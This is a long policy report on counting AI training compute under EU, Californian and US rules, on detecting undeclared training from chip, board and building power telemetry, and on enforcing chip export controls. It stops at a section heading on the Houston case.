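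Reinforcement learning compute is harder for outsiders to estimate. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6. If the 100-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion tokens and learned from all of them, the stage would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If it learned from only a tenth of them, the stage would take 2.6 × 10²³. Developers know both token counts but rarely publish them. The hardware formula doesn't solve the problem either, because chips usually run at much lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

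### What European and Californian law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties for models with "systemic risk". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer may contest the label with evidence about what the model can do. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2025) adds that developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how they estimated the compute.

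The Commission generally wants developers to include in the "cumulative" total all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

Applied to the invented model, this rule can add a lot. Suppose 1 trillion of its 10 trillion training tokens were synthetic, and that another model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens to produce them. Generating them took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third as much as the main run. With the longer version of the reinforcement learning stage, the total is

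6.0 × 10²⁴ + 2.0 × 10²⁴ + 0.8 × 10²⁴ = 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission accepts estimates that, in the developer's best judgement, are within 30% of the right figure. A developer could therefore report 8.8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The Commission does not count computation used for safety tests and other evaluations, for failed experiments that only informed the staff, or for training separate models that score the main model's answers. It also excludes "recomputation of activations", which means repeating some calculations to save memory. A hardware log may include these repeated operations, so the developer has to remove them before comparing the two estimates.

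Adding up the computation used to train a model is easy once someone has decided what to include. That decision is harder when the model is built from other models. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights (its trained parameters) or merges the weights of several models, the computation used to produce those weights counts. But if the developer uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, the training of the larger model doesn't count. Two models with similar abilities can therefore have very different legal totals, and a regulator may have to examine how a model was developed to decide which rule applies.

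According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider with its own duties if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines also set fallback thresholds in case the modifier doesn't know the original figure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so on a narrow reading the invented model's total would be 6.8 × 10²⁴ in California and 8.8 × 10²⁴ in the EU.

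President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to report to the US government. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also set a capacity threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

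### The limit of 12 million TPP

The US rule of November 2026 again measures capacity, with a much lower limit. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent out H100s to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them. The new rule narrows that gap by setting a limit of 12 million TPP for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will exceed the limit.

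Converting the limit into chips takes one division:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The figure is the same for the H200 and below 380 for the faster B200. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 760 H100s do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The next table shows how long they would take to reach the training compute thresholds.

| Threshold | FLOP | Time for 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU, indicative level for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4 days |
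| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 385 days |
| California | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years |

The limit is strict by these standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to keep companies from these countries from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Nobody could train a model above California's threshold on 760 H100s in a useful time, but a company could use them to train a smaller model or run an existing one for many users, and the rule covers those uses too.

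Since TPP measures speed, the limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are used. A thousand H100s exceed it even if the customer needs them for only a day, in which they would do about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. A customer with 750 H100s stays below it and could do 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, about 270 times as much. Switching to 8-bit numbers could double that yearly total without changing the TPP. But the limit is easier for BIS to check than a limit on operations would be, because an inspector can compare the number of chips with a contract, but would need records of the work itself to check the number of operations.

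### Which chips and customers count together

An operator can't avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because the rule also applies to "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources and workloads and copy data so that they work as one. If two linked sites each gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, they would exceed the limit together, though neither would alone. Almost every data centre is connected to others, so someone has to decide how much sharing makes two of them a single unit.

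A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. No site would exceed the limit, but in 90 days the 3,500 chips could do 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the customer used them all for one training run, it would have to pass data between the sites, and BIS might argue that this linked them. Each operator might not know that the other four existed.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers from the listed countries combined. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "companies", while its background section refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site, their combined total is 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster lists how chips are added together as a key issue for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators consider keeping computing for these customers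 separate from everyone else's.

Finding the customer's ultimate parent is the same problem investigators face with buyers of smuggled chips. BIS requires data centres and exporters to look into direct and indirect ownership, and the rule also covers indirect access. A Singapore company that rents 1,000 H100s may be training its own model, reselling the time to Chinese customers, or doing contract work for one of them. Software can compare names, addresses and payment details, but a lawyer or official has to decide whether the work is "to or for" the Chinese company.

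If a data centre starts by serving local customers and later provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese ones, that change of use needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. The original exporter's paperwork would still accurately describe the plans at the time of sale, but it would not show how the chips are used now.

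Data centres that already served such customers above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so even an operator that counts correctly can't know in advance whether it will get a licence.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, don't need a licence under the rule because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within a day. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s and says that 1,500 of them recommend products. If the exempt chips don't count, the other 500 are below the limit. The contract shows the total, but checking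 how the retailer divides the chips would require an audit or a technical way to tell training from other work.

### Developers' logs and cloud bills

Developers are best placed to count the computing power used in a training run because their training software records the number of tokens, the time each step took and the chips involved. A short program can turn those records into an estimate during the run. Regulators don't normally see the logs. They receive the developer's own figure, and the assumptions behind it if the law requires them.

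Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers that it lacked when the guidelines appeared. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An auditor could use these powers to compare a developer's token counts with its hardware records. The comparison would be quick, but the auditor would first have to confirm that the records were complete, including those for abandoned branches of the run and for synthetic data that another team produced.

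Cloud companies have billing records, which show how many hours a customer rented each type of chip but not what the chips computed. The hours set an upper limit on the amount of computation, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 million with 8-bit ones. A customer billed for 500,000 hours therefore can't have reached the threshold on those chips, while one billed for 5 million may have reached it or may have spent most of that time answering users' questions.

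The ceiling applies only to the chips that a cloud company bills for. A developer can use several cloud companies, or begin a run in its own data centre and finish it elsewhere. No single provider can calculate the total, and a regulator could do so only if all the providers disclosed their records and someone recognised that the accounts belonged to one developer.

Even an accurate monthly total may not show whether a customer exceeded the US limit. A bill for 547,200 H100-hours could mean 760 chips for 30 days, which is about the limit, or 7,600 chips for three days, which is ten times the limit. BIS would need the operator's allocation records, which show how many chips each customer had at any given moment. A program could scan a year of these records in minutes and report every time a customer went over 12 million TPP. It would still depend on the operator for the records and on the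 earlier decisions about ownership and linked sites.

### Estimates from outside the data centre

Outsiders have none of these records. Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports and satellite images, then examines the images together with building permits and company statements. It uses models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost from this evidence, according to its *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research company SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its results to businesses. It adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

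Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for. AI chips produce so much heat that operators place rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and, where they can, count the fans on each one. They use the size and number of fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. To estimate the number of chips, they divide that power by the amount each chip needs, which depends on the model.

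Epoch's launch article, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, says that combining images with permits and hardware specifications can give capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That is probably fair for a site with good permits. But Epoch's researchers warn, according to the technology news site TechSpot, that capacity estimates based on cooling equipment alone can vary by as much as a factor of two depending on fan speed.

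Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry updated in September 2026, gives one such estimate, putting a Google data centre in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The entry gives no error range. If the figure were off by up to a factor of two, the site would have between about 100,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. The real error may well be smaller, because Epoch also used regulatory filings and data on which chips were available.

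The type of chip also adds uncertainty. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power would grow by two-thirds while computing capacity would more than quadruple, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misestimate computing capacity by a factor of more than two. Sales figures can narrow the possibilities by showing which chips a company could have bought by a given date, but a seller's national total doesn't show which buildings the chips went to.

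It is harder to infer what a site has trained than to estimate its capacity. If every chip in Omaha worked on one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the factor-of-two uncertainty and utilisation between 30% and 50%, the range is 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷. Even the bottom of that range is above California's threshold, so an outsider can say with some confidence that Google could train a model above the threshold there. The estimate doesn't show whether Google has done so, since the chips may spend most of their time serving users. Epoch suggests that Google DeepMind uses the site, but marks even that as speculative.

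These methods are of little help with the limit of 12 million TPP. At Omaha's ratio of power to computing capacity, the roughly 760 H100s that reach this limit would need about 0.9 megawatts, or 0.4% of the site's power for computers. A Chinese customer could go from half the limit to twice the limit without the site adding a rooftop fan.

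## Recognising training from telemetry

Measurements from the running machines can help show whether the Chinese retailer is using its 2,000 rented H100s to recommend products or to train a language model, because training has a regular rhythm that most other work lacks. Several research groups tested this in 2026, using sensors that ranged from counters inside the chip to a power meter for the whole building.

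### Why training looks different from serving a model

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, a chip runs some data through the model (the forward pass), works out how to adjust each parameter (the backward pass), and makes the adjustments (the optimizer update). In a large run, thousands of chips work on different data at once and have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so their periods of computing and waiting coincide.

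A chip draws much more power while it computes than while it waits, so the whole data centre's power use rises and falls with each training step. Large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing out these swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives figures of about 100 watts for an idle H100 and 700 for a busy one, with losses in the power supply raising the difference from 600 watts to 667. For 100,000 chips working in sync, that is a swing of about 67 megawatts.

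Power draw in large training runs is commonly assumed to swing about once a second, but reported measurements range from once a second to once every tens of seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion that showed a cycle every 2.5 seconds. The swings at first looked like a grid stability fault.

Serving a model, also called inference, uses power irregularly because users send requests at different times and of different lengths, and the servers add and remove requests at every step. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not create electrical patterns similar to those of training. That is a good rule of thumb, though running a large batch of stored questions overnight may also produce a regular cycle.

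### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that any monitoring program can read. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, which measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. More detailed profiling tools can make a program take 13 to 54 times as long, which rules them out for continuous monitoring.

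Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. They cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated features for each window, including average power, how much the power varied, whether the power pattern repeated at regular intervals, and how closely power followed memory use. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window as training or not. They put all windows from a run in either the training data or the test data, because near-identical windows in both would have inflated the score.

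The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% whichever model they held out. But all nine had run much the same programs, so this tested the detector on new chips running familiar workloads. When they instead held out one kind of ordinary workload at a time, an early version of the detector averaged 97.6%.

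A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that never trains anything would produce about 88 false flags a day, and a thousand such chips would produce about 88,000. Most of these flags would probably come from a few programs that resemble training. As with smuggling in customs data, the rarer training is at a site, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. A regulator could raise the threshold to get fewer false flags, but would then miss more training.

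Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to remain a useful clue because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it once. But that comparison holds only for equal amounts of text, and none of the nine counters records how much text a chip has processed. A busy inference server can use as much energy in an hour as a training server, so the pattern over time still matters.

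All these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. A cloud company monitoring its tenants is in a fairly good position to ensure this, because a tenant controls the programs on a rented machine but not the software underneath them. A regulator monitoring the owner of the machines is in a much worse position, because the owner controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the regulator would need a protected path for reading the counters, signed data, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring program.

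In the Chinese retailer's case, the cloud company could read the counters itself and find out which of the 2,000 chips were being used for training. This would narrow the question but not settle it. Companies also train recommender systems, so evidence of training wouldn't show that the work falls outside the exemption.

### Current at the board

An inspector who doesn't trust the counters can clamp a sensor around the chip's power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, using a Rogowski probe, a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. They sampled the probe's signal from one H200 ten million times a second, in five-second traces.

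The 930 traces cover seventeen open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, for 680 traces. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, recorded ten times each. Their detector, also built from random forests, first classifies a trace as AI or non-AI work, then classifies AI work as training or inference. On models it had not been trained on, it was right 97% of the time. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

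The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, while the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current briefly dips. Inference has no update, so it lacks this dip. The detector was still 94.6% accurate when it used only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, which suggests that cheaper recording equipment would be enough.

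The experiment was easier than real monitoring in two ways. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a large run with steps tens of seconds apart could contain none. Their inference traces also covered only prompt processing and left out generating answers, which takes up much of a real server's time.

Some evidence already suggests that the 97% would not hold for other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors to new recordings of an H200. When the chip was only reading prompts, one detector labelled 2.4% of the windows as training and the other labelled all of them. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of the gap, but an inspector with only one of these detectors would not have known which result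 to expect.

Kimpson proposes a different test, which checks whether the chip is doing the work that its operator declared. Inspectors record the current while the chip does each permitted kind of work. An Isolation Forest, the method that another study used to find unusual trades, is trained on these recordings, and a second set of recordings sets the threshold for calling something unusual. The monitor then checks a five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are unusual.

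The monitor needs no examples of forbidden work. In a test on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the remaining 28 minutes of inference, which is too short a period to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour.

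An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that anyone broke the agreement.

The monitor also depends on the quality of the original recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged all of it, which was annoying but easy to notice. A less obvious mistake was to include idle time in the recordings that set the threshold but leave it out of those the model learned from. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and an official would have taken the lack of alarms for good behaviour. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and occasionally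 run some known training to check that the alarm goes off.

### Power at the building

A single meter on a building's power supply can cover thousands of chips, but it measures the total power drawn by everything behind it, including other customers' jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the training cycle in that total.

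The main difficulty is that the cycle drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheated processor or congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency will lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that searches for a frequency that drifts slowly.

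1. Take five minutes of power readings and subtract the average, so that only the swings remain.
2. Divide them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. A frequency of median strength scores 0, and one ten times as strong scores about 2.3.
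4. Find the path through the frames with the highest total score. A path picks one frequency per frame and loses one point for every step up or down to a neighbouring frequency.
5. Divide the best total by 36 and flag the window if the result is above a threshold, about 0.91 in the study.

As a formula,

final score = (sum of the 36 frequency scores − number of frequency steps) / 36.

A training run that scored 2.3 in every frame and drifted by ten steps over the five minutes would have a final score of (36 × 2.3 − 10) / 36, or about 2.0, well above the threshold. Inference also produces strong frequencies by chance, but they jump around from frame to frame. A path that moved eight steps each time to follow them would gain 83 points and lose 280, so the best path stays with weaker frequencies. One inference trace in the study scored 0.73.

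There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead keeps only the best path so far that ends at each frequency. To extend the paths by one frame, it compares the 23 saved paths for each of the 23 frequencies. That takes 529 comparisons per frame and fewer than 20,000 for the whole window.

In simulations where nobody tried to hide the training, the tracker detected every run when the drift was small or moderate and 96% of runs when it was very large, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% with a drift that the tracker followed perfectly.

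A basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because a reading that spans a whole one-second cycle averages out the cycle's high and low parts.

All of these figures come from simulated power data. The training part follows a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They took its settings from published measurements but couldn't test it on data from whole facilities, which companies keep private. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. The 1% false-alarm rate is therefore the weakest of their figures, since it depends on what inference looks like. It also rests on only 2 false alarms in 200 training-free traces, so even in the simulation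 the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

Better data are slowly appearing. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a public collection of detailed GPU power traces from fine-tuning and inference, though GPU traces differ from readings at a building's power supply. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres and similar large loads and found no model of a particular facility that anyone had validated against an independent measured disturbance. Those models mostly deal with grid faults rather than training cycles, but the lack of validation shows how little measured data researchers have from real sites.

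Real swings could be easier or harder to detect than the simulated ones. The simulation assumes that power falls by about 30% while chips communicate, but *EasyRider* describes larger drops, of 80% to 95%. However, operators may have to smooth out these swings, which would make them harder to detect. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a data centre's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, which includes the tracker's whole range. A run on 100,000 H100s could exceed that limit, so its operator would need to smooth the load. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes work on the same problem by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. A meter for detecting training would have to sit between the chips and the smoothing equipment.

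The tracker detects any regular cycle, whatever its cause, and a chip's own power-management system can create one. Kimpson and colleagues also tested more elaborate detectors, which misclassified both a repeating non-AI program and regular bursts of inference requests as training at least 97% of the time.

Metering is also limited by the training run's share of the load. In the main simulations, the run accounted for 90% of the AI computing power behind the meter. But a Chinese customer at the limit of 12 million TPP would be only a tiny part of the load at a site as big as Google's in Omaha. An operator would do better to meter that customer's racks or read the counters on its chips to find out what it was doing.

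### Three false alarms a day

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them. A site that never trains anything would therefore produce

288 × 0.01 = 2.88,

or about three false alarms a day. The chance of a full day without one is only about 6%. Across the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, there would be about 285 false alarms a day and 104,000 a year.

Officials can reduce false alarms by combining windows before contacting anyone. If errors in different windows are independent, a site with no training has only a 0.07% chance of ten or more flagged windows in a day. An undisguised run that lasts all day and is caught by the tracker in 96% of windows would produce about 276. An official could therefore ignore any day with fewer than ten flags and miss almost no undisguised runs of an hour or more.

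Counting has the drawback that someone must wait until the end of the day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a running score that can raise an alarm at any time. For each window, the program calculates p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. It then multiplies the running score by

1 / (2√p).

A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, and one with p = 1 halves it. The alarm goes off when the score passes 1,000. The score starts at 1, so five consecutive windows with p = 0.01, which take 25 minutes, would raise it to 5⁵ = 3,125 and set off the alarm. When there is no training, the multipliers average 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand.

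In 2,000 simulated days without training, the running score raised three false alarms and a counting rule raised two. The running score tends to shrink during long innocent periods, so an official would have to restart it regularly or it would react slowly when training began. With a daily restart and three false alarms per 2,000 days at each site, the 99 sites would produce about 54 false alarms a year, which a small team could investigate.

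The real number would probably be higher, because errors at a single site aren't independent. If a company runs the same innocent batch job every night from midnight to six, the detector could wrongly flag 72 windows in a row, and combining them would make the wrong result look more certain. Someone would have to identify the job and calibrate the detector for that site.

### Closeness, signal quality and trust

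| | Counters on the chip | Current at the board | Power at the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Readings per second | 1, from nine counters | 10 million | 20, though 2 can be enough |
| One sensor covers | one chip | one chip | the whole site |
| Tested on | nine GPU models | one H200 | simulated data |
| Main result | 98.9% of training windows caught, 3.06% false alarms | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | at least 96% of undisguised runs caught, 1% false alarms |
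| Who controls the readings | whoever controls the machine's software | the inspector | the inspector or the utility |

Measuring at the board gives the most detailed signal, and an inspector can own the probe. But a site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 probes or a rota of spot checks, and somebody has to enter the building to fit them. Counters need no new equipment, and having nine different measurements partly makes up for their slowness. They are the obvious choice for a cloud company that wants to know what its tenants are doing, but the weakest choice when the suspect owns the chips.

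The building meter is the easiest to keep out of the operator's control, but its signal is the least informative. Cheerla points out that readings at the grid connection can't always show why power draw has changed. A drop may look the same whether a job has ended or the site has switched to backup power.

Disguising training made it harder to detect at all three places, but usually also made it slower or less efficient. Retraining the detectors or observing for longer recovered much of the lost detection performance.

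These methods could also work in sequence. A building meter could run all the time, and an alarm that lasted for hours could lead to a request for the counter logs or an inspection with a probe. This would limit expensive visits to a few sites, although an official would still have to judge whether an operator's explanation was good enough to justify cancelling a visit.

### Recognising training is not measuring it

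Even a perfect detector would show only that someone was training a model, not how large the training run was. The amount of computation can be estimated by dividing the energy used by the energy per operation, but the energy per operation varies enormously.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy an A100 chip uses per operation. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because operations on longer numbers take more energy. One kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, could correspond to anything from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a factor of 25. If an inspector knew the chip was using 16-bit numbers, the range would narrow to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The remaining factor of two comes mostly from the values the chip multiplies.

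The three researchers then calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Their cautious upper limit was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity over the same period in the number format its operator had declared. The figure can exceed 1 because undeclared work could use the faster 8-bit format. With the most demanding set of extra checks, which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity.

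Recognising training from telemetry shows how long the training lasted. An analyst who also knows how many chips took part can calculate an upper limit on the computation. But a building meter doesn't show the number of chips, and 90 days of detected training could mean one large model or a dozen small ones trained one after another. Legal thresholds apply to the total computation for a single model, so officials would still need the developer's records to decide whether any model had crossed a threshold.

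### Who controls the sensor

The difficulty with the building-level method is getting permission to install a trusted meter, or to use an existing one for this purpose. Suitable equipment already exists. Dominion made its year of recordings with phasor measurement units, grid instruments that typically report 30 or 60 times a second, far faster than the tracker needs.

Utilities are one possible source. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a method that uses only the one-second readings that grid operators already collect. Their program checks whether the power at several substations rises and falls together, as it would if one training run were spread over several sites. For three substations with equal swings and an average correlation of ρ, their index is

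(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, as a way to protect the power supply. It equals about 0.33 when the three are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. It would not detect a training run at a single site. One reading a second is too slow for the Viterbi tracker, which detected only 33% of runs at that rate.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, points out that using a utility's data also requires the utility's cooperation. An American utility might share its records under US law, but BIS could hardly expect the same from a utility in China, and in Malaysia access would depend on the government. Monthly electricity bills can't replace detailed utility data, because a large load alone doesn't identify an AI site. The review cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres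 worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, many of which do ordinary computing.

A cloud company owns the machines in its data centre and can write monitoring into its contracts with tenants. In principle, the telemetry that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects could feed a training detector. A government that doesn't trust the cloud company would need a law that lets inspectors install their own sensors. If the site is in another country, it would need the host government's consent, which between rivals would probably require a treaty. BIS might get some operators to agree by requiring a meter as a condition of an export licence, but the host government could still object to American equipment in its data centres.

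Operators would also have reasons to object. Gargiulo and Kulp expect board-level probes to require regular access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. They also cite research in which observers worked out a neural network's design from a chip's physical signals. A fast probe could therefore expose trade secrets that two readings a second at the building's power supply would not. Any agreement would have to settle who owns the sensor, who may open it for repairs, how many readings it takes, and which of them leave the building.

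## Turning a lead into a legal case

An alarm that lasts all night or a chip that stops responding gives an official a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify anyone who broke the law. Before a US court or BIS can punish someone, investigators have to show what the goods were, where they went and who sent them there. In a criminal case, they also have to show what that person knew. They have to gather the evidence lawfully, or a judge may keep it from the jury.

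### What the government has to prove

If a distributor in Texas sold 40 AI servers to a company in Malaysia and the servers are now in Shenzhen, prosecutors would have to establish that the servers were controlled, that sending them to Shenzhen required a licence at the time, that nobody had one, and that the distributor took part. BIS can answer the licensing questions from its own files, but identifying the goods can be harder. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in a Houston case, describes a large consignment that BIS agents detained in New Jersey in May 2025. The agents couldn't classify 14 boxes of H200s because they didn't know the specifications, and they couldn't identify the model of another 23 Nvidia boards because someone had altered the labels.

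The distributor's state of mind is usually the hardest part to prove. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include both being sure of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning more. Suppose the distributor knew that the Malaysian company's office had enough power for only two of its 40 servers, and a salesman wrote to a colleague that it was better not to ask about the other 38. Even if nobody had mentioned China, BIS could argue that the distributor knew the servers were going somewhere else.

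The case depends on how high the seller believed the risk was. If a screening program at BIS gives the Malaysian company a 90% risk score and the distributor never hears about it, the score is not evidence of what the distributor knew. BIS can create such evidence by sending a "red flag" letter that warns the distributor about the buyer. If the distributor ships more servers after reading the letter, prosecutors can show the letter to a jury.

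A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip rules, requires that the defendant acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Few people put that knowledge in writing, so prosecutors look for behaviour that an honest trader would have little reason for, such as inventing a customer or telling colleagues to delete messages.

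### Administrative penalties and criminal charges

BIS can punish companies itself through an administrative case, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The same conduct can lead to both.

| | Administrative case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | BIS | Justice Department |
| Who decides | an administrative law judge, then a senior Commerce official, unless the company settles | a jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty |
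| Standard of proof | more likely than not | beyond reasonable doubt |
| State of mind | often irrelevant | wilfulness |
| Largest penalty | about $374,000 (2025 figure) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is more, and loss of export rights | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

For many violations, BIS doesn't have to prove knowledge in an administrative case, so a company can owe a penalty for an honest mistake. BIS must still prove knowledge where the rule itself requires it, as many end-use controls do. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS a $300 million administrative penalty over sales to Huawei, with no criminal charge. For a company shown to have unlawfully exported $510 million of servers, the maximum penalty would be $1.02 billion, twice their value.

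A fine is less useful against a shell company with no assets. BIS can instead issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from dealing in US exports for up to 180 days and can be renewed. To get one, the enforcement office has to show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation, but it doesn't have to finish a case first, which may take years.

### How agents built the Houston case

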